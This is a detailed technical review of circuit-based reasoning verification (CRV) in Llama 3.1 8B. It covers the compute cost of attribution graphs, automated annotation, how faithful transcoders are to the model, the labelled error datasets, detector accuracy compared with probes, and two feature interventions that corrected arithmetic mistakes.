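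Memory may run out first. Each backward pass computes a weight for every active feature that could affect the target, and the library needs these weights to decide what to trace next. At four bytes each, the weights for the last step would need more than twice the memory of an H200. Hanna and colleagues warn that the matrix of these weights can become prohibitively large for long inputs.

The limit of 4,096 features keeps the number of passes constant, but it leaves out a larger share of the computation as the text gets longer. The omitted features should be the least influential, although the library estimates their influence from an incomplete graph. Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on short problems, so their results do not show whether a graph limited this way would still be useful after 5,000 tokens. Each graph also takes the earlier steps as given, so it does not trace why the model wrote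 them.

A probe needs almost none of these resources, because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway as it writes. For a 25-token step, the simplest probe in Zhao and colleagues' tests averages 25 vectors and multiplies the result by about 4,100 weights. That takes roughly 110,000 operations, about ten billion times fewer than tracing a step after 200 tokens. To justify the extra resources, CRV has to detect errors much better than probes and other low-compute checks, or help people understand those errors.

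### Reading the graphs

CRV's error detector works without anyone reading the graphs, but people have to read them to find out what went wrong, as Zhao and colleagues did when they linked 7\*14=98 to a multiplication feature. This is slow because a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

Researchers simplify a graph by grouping features with similar roles into supernodes. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt, so they treated the three features as one.

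*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that annotating a graph in full can take a researcher one to two hours. At that rate, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need at least 78 years to annotate the graphs for CRV's arithmetic dataset. If about a quarter of the graphs gave useful insight, as in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers would spend four to eight hours for each useful graph.

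### Automating the annotation

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tried to form supernodes automatically, for example by clustering features with similar decoder vectors, but no method worked for all the groupings they needed. Two more recent methods do better on simple questions, but both were developed on Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model than the one used in CRV.

Patel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, for this. The model first describes each feature using five texts that activate it and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into supernodes, adds the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges duplicates and corrects mistakes. This costs about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph with 40 to 80 features, and about $0.60 for one with around 585. Annotating all of CRV's arithmetic steps would cost roughly $8,000 to $93,000,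 although a user could save money by annotating only the steps that the detector flags.

The method was tested on 100 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It found a supernode for the intermediate answer, such as Texas, in 97 cases. It missed the relevant features in two others, and in the last case the pruned graph contained no relevant features.

They also compared its supernodes with human-made ones on 15 graphs. A language model read a description of each supernode and had to pick which five of ten texts activated the supernode's features. It was right 81.8% of the time for the human supernodes and 82.1% for those that GPT-5 mini made from the 100 most influential features. Guessing would give 50%. These scores show that the supernodes have a consistent meaning, but not that the supernodes explain the model's answer.

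On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about. This seriously limits CRV, because a label such as "numbers" would not help anyone find a mistake in a sum. The labels are based on what each feature responds to in general, and don't take into account its layer, token or connections to other features.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes a method that takes more account of the original prompt. A language model writes four or five sentences that resemble the prompt but vary its content. The method records where each feature activates in these sentences, then uses fixed rules to assign it a role. For example, a feature that always activates on "Texas" probably represents Texas, while one that activates just before "Austin" probably makes the model say "Austin". On the Dallas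 question, this method placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes, whereas a human annotator had placed 21 features in five.

They then tested whether the supernodes could change the model's answer. They gave the model a question about a city in another state, suppressed the supernodes for that state and amplified those for Texas, to see if it would answer "Austin". This worked for 40 of the 49 other states, compared with 38 when they used the human supernodes for Texas and none when they used random features. They counted a state as a success if any of several combinations of supernodes worked, so these figures show how often the model's answer could be changed after trying several combinations.

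The results were less consistent on other topics. With the same method, Birardi and Paulo could swap the answer in 77.8% of pairs of questions about who wrote a book, but only 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters. With random features, the rate never exceeded 7.6%. Each graph took 14 to 24 minutes, including the time to build it, on one L4, a fairly modest Nvidia GPU. Birardi and Paulo tested only factual questions with one intermediate answer, so it is unclear whether the method would work on a chain of calculations.

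Cheap annotation also makes it practical to search many graphs for a few interesting ones. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia extracts and had another model, GPT-5.4, rate how interesting they were. They looked at the top ten themselves and found two worth reporting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model's next word was "Fork". Features for rivers were already active, although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". A similar search could pick out unusual errors from thousands of flagged steps.

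### Attribution without transcoders

Some failures can be traced without transcoders. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the first wrong token in a model's output and a token that would have put the model back on track, then trace the difference between their logits. In one example, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. Here, the aim is to explain why the comma scored higher than "and".

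Their method is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the difference in logits back through the original network and divides it among the inputs at each stage. It multiplies each activation by the effect that a small change in it would have on the difference. A single modified backward pass calculates these effects and is enough to produce a heatmap of how much each input token favoured the wrong output or the right one. In the example, the word "commas" should have counted strongly against the comma, but it had little effect in the 0.6-billion-parameter model. It did count against the comma in the 4-billion-parameter version.

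If the heatmap does not explain the error, they build a graph. Each node is a token's whole vector at one layer, rather than a single feature, so the graph is much coarser than CRV's. Building it still requires many backward passes, which they run in batches as *circuit-tracer* does. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, they report 3 seconds for 754 tokens and 13 seconds for 1,508. Large batches helped less on long texts. With the smallest model, handling 16 targets at once was 13 times as fast as handling them one by one for 63 tokens, but less than twice as fast for 1,508 tokens, where batches of 8 were faster than batches of 16. If CRV's backward passes behave the same way, its batches of 16 would also save less time on long chains of thought.

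Tan and colleagues applied the method to failures on four widely used benchmarks, which test instruction following, coding, mathematics and tool use. The tool-use inputs averaged more than 12,000 tokens, far longer than any in the CRV experiments. For instruction following, coding and tool use, the heatmap alone showed a plausible cause in most of the cases they analysed, usually that the model had given too little weight to a relevant part of the input.

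Mathematics was harder, and many of its failures remained unexplained even with a graph. In one case, the model continued "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4" with the digit 0 instead of 1. The input contains everything the model needs, so a heatmap of the input helps little. The mistake is in the calculation, and a graph that treats each token's vector as a single node cannot show the parts of that calculation. Tan and colleagues suggest that tracing individual neurons might reveal them. Transcoder features offer a similar level of detail, which is a reason to use them for arithmetic errors despite the extra computation.

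Some of these explanations have experimental support. On 60 failures, Tan and colleagues hid the input tokens that the heatmap ranked highest, one after another, until the model no longer gave the wrong token. This always worked, and took an average of 1.7 tokens, compared with 3.7 for a simpler method based on ordinary gradients. However, the model did not necessarily give the right answer afterwards. Deciding whether a heatmap or graph explains a failure is also partly a matter of judgement. Two annotators working separately agreed on only half of the mathematics cases. On the coding cases, their agreement rose from 47% to 88% after they discussed their definitions.

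The method also depends on work that CRV's detector is meant to do. Someone has to know that the answer is wrong, find the first wrong token and choose a better one. Tan and colleagues used four language models and human annotators to find the errors, and could identify a suitable pair of tokens for only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. For all but the tool-use tasks, they also switched off the models' extended reasoning, because it is harder to tell where an error began when a model reconsiders its work. Contrastive attribution therefore takes less compute to investigate some known errors, but it cannot replace a detector that looks for unknown ones.

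## How faithfully transcoders stand in for the model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it explains a reasoning step in the original model only if the two models work the same way. Researchers check this by comparing the models' outputs, measuring how much of a graph leads back to error nodes, and making the same change inside both models to see whether they respond alike. A transcoder can do well on one of these tests and poorly on another.

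### Matching the model's outputs

Ameisen and colleagues ran their 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder in place of every MLP and no error nodes to correct it. With their largest transcoder, which has 10 million features, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts on which the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% probability, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, trained on GPT-2 Small.

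These figures are low given how well the transcoders reproduce the MLPs' outputs. In the 18-layer model, the average reconstruction error was only about 11.5%. But the errors compound, because an error in one layer changes the input to the next, whose transcoder was trained only on the original model's activations.

Attribution graphs avoid this problem by adding error nodes. These guarantee that the outputs match, so matching outputs are not evidence that the two models compute the answer the same way.

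### How much of a graph leads back to error nodes

Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so every path traced back from the output ends at either an input token or an error node. The replacement score is the share of influence that comes from input tokens. The completeness score, which is more lenient, measures how much of each node's input doesn't come from error nodes and gives more weight to influential nodes.

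Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 80% of its input from a token and 20% from another error node. The completeness score is 0.8, because each node is 80% explained. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a longer path would lower it further.

Ameisen and colleagues give completeness and replacement scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their model completed with "telephone". The cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness, and the per-layer transcoders scored 0.78. Their replacement scores differed much more, at 0.61 and 0.37 respectively.

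Path length may explain most of that gap. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 arrows in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer one. Raising each graph's completeness score to the power of its average path length gives about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the real replacement scores. The cross-layer transcoder may therefore do better mainly because its paths are shorter, not because it explains each node better. Shorter paths are an advantage only if the original model's computation is equally short.

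Cross-layer transcoders also did better than per-layer ones in a 2025 replication on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B by researchers from five organisations, though Lindsey and colleagues describe the per-layer results as not dramatically worse.

Scores tend to be lower for larger models. Shabalin and Piotrowski report a median replacement score for per-layer transcoders of 0.62 on Gemma 3 1B and 0.49 on Gemma 3 27B. The medians for Qwen3 8B and 14B were 0.49 and 0.40. Within each family, the transcoders have the same number of features per layer, but the larger models have more layers in which errors can enter. If CRV's transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B score similarly, error nodes account for about half of the influence in CRV's graphs.

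Pruning leaves even less of the computation explained. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got a completeness score of 0.87 when they kept 236 nodes. Pruning at 80%, as CRV does, left 55 nodes and lowered the score to 0.70.

Bringing the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's does not necessarily improve the graphs. In the replication, Lindsey and colleagues trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further for this purpose. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705.

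### Comparing responses to interventions

Interventions test more directly whether a graph describes the mechanism correctly. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features to check their influence measure, they also recorded the effect on later features. The graphs' predicted influence had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with these effects, where 1 would mean that the graphs ranked the effects in exactly the right order.

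This experiment somewhat favoured the graphs because it kept attention patterns frozen, as they are in the graphs. Under those conditions an arrow's direct effect is almost certain to appear, so the real test is whether knock-on effects appear too. If feature A activates B and B activates C, switching off A should also weaken C.

The same researchers also made identical changes to the original model and to the replacement model with its error nodes, and compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The discrepancies compounded with each further layer. The direction of the effects drifted gradually, but their size could become badly wrong. The researchers suspect the errors in size arise because the replacement model's normalisation is frozen, so it cannot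 rescale a vector that an intervention has made much larger. A graph is therefore more trustworthy about features a few layers apart than about a long chain from the first layers to the last.

Larger transcoders did not solve this problem. Adding features improved the completeness and replacement scores, but by less each time, probably because each remaining concept matters in fewer texts. Responses to interventions became slightly less faithful.

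The reason for that decline is uncertain. Transcoders are trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs on ordinary text, not to respond to changes as the MLPs would. Larger transcoders also tend to learn narrower features, as the researchers found when they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve. An intervention might move the model into a state that a different narrow feature should handle, which would give a larger transcoder more chances to respond wrongly.

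Another approach is to trace a mechanism researchers already understand. Goodfire used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", after which GPT-2 should predict a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones, depending on the starting year. The cross-layer transcoder also had features that promoted large numbers, but the most influential one favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. Another was active only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714. Some of the difference may be because Goodfire chose features using a single prompt, whereas the earlier researchers combined many.

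### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

Some researchers argue that cross-layer transcoders have short paths partly because their training encourages them to leave out intermediate steps. The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on a feature's activation and the length of all its decoder columns joined into one vector. If one feature writes a column of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has a length of √4 = 2. Four features that each write one such column to a single layer have a total length of 4. The penalty is therefore usually lower when one early feature replaces several later ones. With TopK, the extra columns add no penalty because only the number of active features matters.

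A toy network shows how this can go wrong. It computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The first layer has four neurons:

*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1)

*f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)

*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1)

*h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

The second layer combines their outputs:

*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1)

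If both pairs differ, two of the first-layer neurons output 1, so *i* is 1. Otherwise *i* is 0.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each recognised one of the four combinations that make the expression true, and wrote the answer straight to the second layer's output. A graph of this transcoder would wrongly suggest that the answer does not depend on the intermediate results. Per-layer transcoders kept both steps, because their first-layer features cannot write to the second layer's output.

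One reader of the argument asked for an input on which the shortcut gives a different answer, since an unfaithful graph matters most when it leads to wrong predictions about new cases. Such inputs are easy to construct. For example, a shortcut could sum ReLU(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* − 3) and three similar features with the signs changed, which would equal *i* on all 16 inputs. But if *a* = 2, *b* = −1 and *c* = *d* = 1, then *i* is 1 and the sum is 0. Another reader objected that the missing step might not matter, because one layer is enough to compute the original function. The reply was that a transcoder is supposed to show how the original model computes it.

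It is harder to tell whether this happens in real language models. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all contributions to the output came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but were spread evenly across layers with per-layer transcoders. The two kinds of graph also differed on how the model completes the MIT software licence, in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and changing these features made the model write "selling" instead. The cross-layer graph had no such features and looked like pure memorisation. Nobody knows the model's true mechanism, so the per-layer graph could be the misleading one. The proposed remedy is to penalise each decoder column separately, but a reader who had tried this with Qwen3 saw little change in how active features were distributed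 across layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found some further evidence, which they call preliminary, in two public cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any of the model's neurons, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged the risk. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their per-layer graph had a path through seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other.

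CRV uses per-layer transcoders, so it cannot use this shortcut. As a result, the paths in its attribution graphs are longer, and error nodes probably have more influence.

### Are transcoder features just neurons?

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski raised a more basic doubt about what transcoders add. They compared the features of 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the MLPs that the transcoders imitate. They called a feature a neuron feature if its encoder row matched a neuron's input weights and its decoder column matched the same neuron's output weights, both with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

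Neuron features were a minority but were active much more often than other features. The researchers also measured a transcoder for Llama 3.1 8B that has about 131,000 features per layer, the same number as CRV's. Two-thirds of the way through the model, neuron features made up 16.2% of the transcoder's features but 59.2% of activations. In Gemma 3 27B, they accounted for 82.8% of activations. The figures depend on the layer and the threshold. With the stricter threshold, neuron features made up 14% to 59% of active features in the second half of each model and were usually rarer in the first half.

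The other features seemed to have less to do with the MLP's computation. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the researchers compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, which are matrices describing how a small change in each input would affect each output. The cosine similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone, but about 0.05 for all the other features together. This test covers only small changes, so the other features may still play a role in larger ones.

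Many features also failed to reappear when the researchers retrained the same transcoder from a different random start. With TopK, which CRV uses, about 16,500 of 128,000 features were stable, meaning they had a close match in the second run, and around two-thirds of those were neuron features. A transcoder with a million features had only 22,000 stable ones. Most of the extra features seem to depend on the random start, which could help explain why larger transcoders bring diminishing returns. JumpReLU transcoders were more stable. One with 262,000 features had about 67,000 stable ones, most of them not neuron features.

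Arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B is the case closest to CRV. Earlier researchers had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a public transcoder that write to the same part of the residual stream, 63 of them closely matched to those neurons. Removing all 87 cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, nearly as far as removing the neurons did (23.6%). Removing only the 63 cut it to 75.2%. Removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, and the researchers regard them as artefacts of training. That is hard to reconcile with how much more damage removing all 87 did than removing only the 63.

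These results weaken the case for training transcoders, because the neurons already provide some of what transcoders do. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) makes the stronger claim that, in some settings, graphs of neurons can be as sparse and faithful as graphs of learned features. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests, neuron graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs built with Google DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma, but not lower than graphs built with TopK transcoders.

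Transcoders can still separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons were active in one layer. One responded to both "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". A transcoder had two features that responded only to "red", and each was roughly a weighted sum of a few neurons. People trying to understand an error may find this separation worth the extra effort. An error detector does not need readable features, so a sensible first experiment would be to train CRV's detector on neuron graphs of the same reasoning steps and measure how much accuracy it loses.

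### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing attention leaves a gap that neither better transcoders nor neurons would fill. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate it with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction, but it misses the interesting part of the computation, which is that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt".

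Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. The researchers asked the model when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. According to the graph, the model answered B because a feature for text after "(B)" was active. This does not explain how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The researchers then found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions confirmed that these features mattered. Their role was missing from the graph because they acted through attention.

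The same could happen with a reasoning step. In the bracket example, the model may have multiplied too early because it attended to the wrong 7. A graph could then show which 7 contributed to the answer, but not why the model attended to it.

In principle, attribution can extend to this choice. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, which depends on the residual stream at that token and at the current one:

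score = (*Qx*) · (*Kz*)

Here *x* is the current token's vector, *z* is the earlier token's vector, and *Q* and *K* are matrices the model learned in training. Both *x* and *z* are sums of contributions from features, so the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. In the Aunt Sally example, an important pair would probably be "this token is Aunt" and "the previous token was Aunt". The difficulty is the number of pairs. If each vector has 1,000 contributions, a single score has a million pairs, and each head computes a separate score for every earlier token. The decision may also be spread over several heads.

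CRV's graphs do not include attention computations. The 2025 overview by Lindsey and colleagues mentions a later method that adds them to attribution graphs, but says that nobody had yet reproduced it on open models.

### What a graph can certify about a step

A graph can show that a feature contributed to a prediction in the replacement model, given the attention patterns that occurred. To show that the original model relied on the feature, researchers have to intervene, as Zhao and colleagues did when they switched off the multiplication feature. Even then, they cannot rule out other causes if much of the influence comes from error nodes.

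Graphs are also poor at explaining mistakes of omission, because they normally include only active features. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features that other features suppress when Claude 3.5 Haiku recognises a name. If the model wrongly suppresses these features and invents an answer, they are an essential part of the explanation but do not appear in the graph. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin". Similarly, finding a feature that should have tracked an open bracket might require a comparison with a correct solution.

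Even a perfectly faithful graph shows only how the model reached its output, not whether that output is correct. CRV therefore trains its detector on steps already labeled correct or incorrect. The detector could work with unfaithful graphs, as long as their measurements differ between correct and incorrect steps. But the graphs must be faithful for anyone to explain or correct an error with them.

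## Predicting from the trace whether a step is correct

Zhao and colleagues needed many reasoning steps labelled correct or incorrect to train CRV's error detector. Public datasets such as PRM800K, which labels each step of maths solutions, contain only text written by other models. CRV also uses the activations that produced each step, so the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems and labelled its steps themselves.

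### Three sets of labelled steps

Two of the datasets contain computer-generated expressions. One has Boolean expressions, which combine True and False with "and", "or" and "not", and the other has arithmetic expressions, which combine single-digit numbers with addition, subtraction and multiplication. Each expression has 3, 5, 7 or 10 operators, and there are 10,000 of each length, except for the shortest Boolean expressions, which have fewer possible forms. The third dataset is the test set of GSM8K, a widely used collection of school-level word problems.

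The researchers checked the steps in the generated problems in two ways. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, was given the correct answer and judged each step. They also had the smaller model write out the remaining expression after each step, and a program tested whether its value had changed. For example, after working out 3+5=8 in (3+5)\*2, the model should write 8\*2, and both expressions equal 16. They kept only the steps on which the two checks agreed. GSM8K problems have no expression to simplify, so those labels come from the larger model alone. In all three datasets, they dropped every step after a solution's first error.

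| Dataset | Steps | Share incorrect | Incorrect steps, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 250 |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 1,900 |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 580 |

Llama makes mistakes more often than the first two error rates suggest. It got 47% of the arithmetic problems with ten operators wrong, and its accuracy at each length implies about 9,250 wrong answers. Almost every wrong answer should contain a first incorrect step, but the arithmetic dataset has only about a fifth as many incorrect steps as that. Most of the missing errors were probably steps on which the two checks disagreed. The Boolean dataset seems to have lost an even larger share, perhaps because a wrong simplification has a good chance of giving the right value when only two are possible. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their filter especially removes ambiguous errors. CRV's results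 on these two datasets therefore show how well it detects fairly clear mistakes.

GSM8K has the opposite problem. The smaller model answered 75.82% of the 1,319 test problems correctly, leaving about 320 wrong answers. But the larger model marked about 580 steps as incorrect, at most one per solution. If the dataset has one solution per problem, at least 250 of these steps come from solutions that reached the right answer. The smaller model may have recovered from some of these errors, but others are probably correct steps that the larger model mislabeled. In a check on about 700 Boolean and arithmetic steps, the larger model agreed with human annotators 84.1% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 87.3% of the time.

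### From a graph to a verdict

For each labelled step, CRV builds an attribution graph at the step's last token, prunes it and reduces it to about 55 numbers. These fall into three families:

- Global statistics include the number of active features, the number of feature nodes and error nodes left after pruning, and the probability of the likeliest next token.
- Node statistics describe how much influence the nodes have, how strongly the features are active and how many of them are in each of the model's 32 layers.
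- Topological statistics describe the graph's shape, such as the share of possible arrows that exist, whether a few nodes act as hubs, and the length of the shortest path from the input to the output. Zhao and colleagues thought a long or missing path might mean that the model was ignoring part of the problem.

None of these numbers identifies a particular feature, so the detector can register that some feature is unusually active but not what that feature represents, such as multiplication.

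The detector is a gradient boosting classifier, which builds a series of small decision trees. One tree might split the steps by their number of active features and then by their strongest activation. Each new tree is trained to correct the earlier trees' remaining errors, and a step's score is the sum of the trees' outputs.

Zhao and colleagues compared CRV with five black-box scores and five gray-box methods, including two probes. The table gives the best baseline result for each measure, so the baseline results in one row can come from different methods.

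| Dataset | AUROC, CRV | AUROC, best rival | AUPR, CRV | AUPR, best rival | FPR@95, CRV | FPR@95, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 58.81 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 79.17 | 88.42 |
| Arithmetic | 92.47 | 76.45 | 28.92 | 5.59 | 37.09 | 63.33 |
| GSM8K | 70.17 | 62.55 | 14.3 | 10.80 | 79.61 | 86.34 |

CRV did better than the other methods on every measure, and by a large margin on arithmetic. Among the other methods, energy, a score that combines all the model's logits, had the highest AUROC on arithmetic and GSM8K. The probability of the most likely token had the highest AUROC on Boolean problems.

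These comparisons give CRV an advantage over every method except the two probes, because the other methods did not learn from labelled steps. That advantage depends on having labels from the right domain. A detector trained on arithmetic scored only 57.04 on GSM8K, below the energy baseline. The Boolean figures are also uncertain, because the researchers tested on a random fifth of the generated steps, which would contain only about 50 Boolean errors. They give no error bars.

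### What the detector relies on

To find out which measurements matter, Zhao and colleagues retrained the arithmetic detector without each family in turn.

| Measurements used | AUROC | AUPR | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three families | 92.47 | 28.92 | 37.09 |
| Without global statistics | 89.62 | 24.35 | 44.54 |
| Without node statistics | 88.31 | 23.25 | 49.07 |
| Without topological statistics | 90.89 | 26.83 | 39.19 |

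The topological measurements, which describe the graph's shape, mattered least. A detector without them still scored 90.89, well above any rival. The families of measurements overlap, so a small drop in score when one is removed does not prove that it contains little information. A more useful test would be to train a detector on only the measurements that need no tracing, such as the number of active features and the probability of the next token. If it did nearly as well, most of CRV's computation would be unnecessary for detecting errors. The paper does not report such a test.

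The number of active features may measure little more than the length of the text. CRV's transcoders allow 4,096 active features per token, so the count should be almost proportional to the number of tokens. Zhao and colleagues' conference poster shows counts of roughly 0.5 to 2 million for GSM8K, which would correspond to texts of about 120 to 490 tokens.

This count also separates correct from incorrect GSM8K steps better than the other four measurements on the poster. The average counts for the two groups differ by 0.855 standard deviations, compared with 0.600 for the density of the graph. If both groups are roughly normally distributed with the same spread, the AUROC from the count alone would be:

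AUROC = Φ(0.855 / √2) ≈ 0.73, or 73 on the percentage scale

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The estimate is slightly higher than the full detector's 70.17. Real counts will not fit these assumptions exactly, but a detector using only text length might do about as well as CRV on GSM8K.

Length could predict errors because harder problems tend to have longer solutions and an incorrect step is always the last one kept from its solution. The labelling rules also count introductory phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step" as correct, and these usually come first. Length probably explains less of the arithmetic result, because CRV kept its lead when the researchers tested problems with 5, 7 and 10 operators separately, and problems with the same number of operators should have solutions of similar length. Steps still come at different points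 in a solution, so a detector based on length would be a useful comparison for arithmetic too.

CRV traces the token that follows the step, so the graph for 7\*14=98 shows how the model computes what it writes after 98, when the mistake is already in the text. The detector may therefore be picking up the model's response to an error as well as the computation that caused it.

Zhao and colleagues also tried building the graph at the last token of the previous step, before the model wrote any of the step being checked. This lowered the AUROC from 92.47 to 85.95 on arithmetic and from 75.87 to 68.66 on Boolean problems, but raised it slightly on GSM8K, from 70.17 to 70.32. The later position was better on only five of the nine measures, although they describe it as better on nearly all. On arithmetic, CRV did better before the model wrote the step than every rival did with the finished step.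 Some sign of trouble therefore comes before the error, although it could mean that the problem is hard rather than that the model has begun a faulty calculation.

The choice of classifier made less difference to the AUROC. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, scored 76.4 on Boolean problems and 73.8 on GSM8K, slightly better than gradient boosting. A random forest, which averages many decision trees trained separately, scored 92.99 on arithmetic and raised the AUPR there from 28.92 to 43.68, but it scored only 61.71 on Boolean problems. Gradient boosting was not the best of the three on any dataset or measure, so CRV's headline results, which use it, are not the best that its measurements can produce. The researchers chose it because it did reasonably well on every dataset.

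### False alarms on word problems

An AUROC of 70 can sound more useful than it is. Suppose CRV checks 1,000 steps from GSM8K, of which 66 are incorrect and 934 correct. To catch 95% of the errors, it has to accept a false positive rate of 79.61%:

0.95 × 66 ≈ 63 errors caught

0.7961 × 934 ≈ 744 correct steps flagged by mistake

CRV would flag 807 of the 1,000 steps, and only about one in 13 of those would be wrong, compared with one in 15 steps picked at random. Someone using CRV to decide which steps to review could skip the other 193, about three of which would contain errors.

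A user could set a higher threshold and accept more missed errors. The AUPR gives a rough idea of the benefit. Averaged over all levels of recall, about one in seven steps flagged on GSM8K is actually wrong. On arithmetic, the detector would catch 11 of 12 errors in 1,000 steps and raise about 366 false alarms. That is much better, but a short program can check these problems with no false alarms.

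CRV also makes little sense as a first filter for a more careful check, because the careful check may take less computation. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model that labelled the steps reads and writes 600 tokens to judge one step. At two operations per weight per token, this takes about 8.4 × 10¹³ operations, about a thirteenth of the estimated 1.1 × 10¹⁵ for tracing a step after 200 tokens. However, the larger model had the correct answer when it labelled the steps, and would be less reliable without it.

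### Two corrected mistakes

Zhao and colleagues think CRV's main advantage is that it helps explain errors, and they support this with two interventions. In the first, the bracket example, the detector flagged 7\*14=98 partly because of an unusually high activation, which the researchers traced to a multiplication feature in the last layer. When they switched that feature off, the model added 7 to 14 instead of multiplying and went on to solve the whole problem.

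The second problem was (-(5+(4\*9))). The model correctly got 41 for the sum inside the brackets, but then treated the minus sign as a subtraction from −1 and wrote −1 − 41 = −42. The detector's measurements suggested that a multiplication signal was missing. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature, the model wrote −1 \* 41 = −41, which is correct.

These experiments show that changing one feature was enough to change the model's next step in each case. That is stronger evidence than a correlation, and it came from the model's behaviour rather than from a graph. But it doesn't show that the reasoning went wrong at that feature. A feature in the last layer has no later layers to influence, so at that token it can only raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens. Setting it to zero may have worked much like forbidding the word "Multiply". The real mistake could have happened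 earlier, when the model failed to track the brackets, and caused the multiplication feature to activate.

A similar objection applies to the second case. Amplifying a multiplication feature makes a model more likely to multiply, and multiplying by −1 happened to be correct here. This doesn't show that the model had failed to multiply because that feature was too weak.

Two chosen examples are also weak evidence of how often this would work. Zhao and colleagues call the study exploratory and do not report how many other errors they tried to correct. They also do not report what happened when they changed other features by the same amount, a comparison that Birardi and Paulo made in their work on supernodes. We would also need to know how often the same change spoils a correct step. The interventions do not test most of the detector's measurements. For instance, nobody has shown that making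 a graph denser or sparser would make a reasoning step more likely to be correct.

### Why the probes did so badly

The case for attribution graphs depends partly on how poorly simpler methods did. Both of CRV's probes were close to chance, with an AUROC between 52.91 and 56.02 on all three datasets. But *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from similar probes. For a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 82 on GSM8K and 84 on MATH, a harder collection of problems.

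The two sets of results are for different tasks, as the comparison for GSM8K shows:

| | Probes of Zhao and colleagues | Probes of Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Reasoning model based on Llama 3.1 8B |
| Text to judge | One reasoning step | A chunk of about 328 tokens that contains an answer |
| Label | Whether the step is correct | Whether the answer is correct |
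| Share incorrect | 6.6% | 29% (in training) |
| Activations | Average over the step, from the best layer | Last token, from the last layer |
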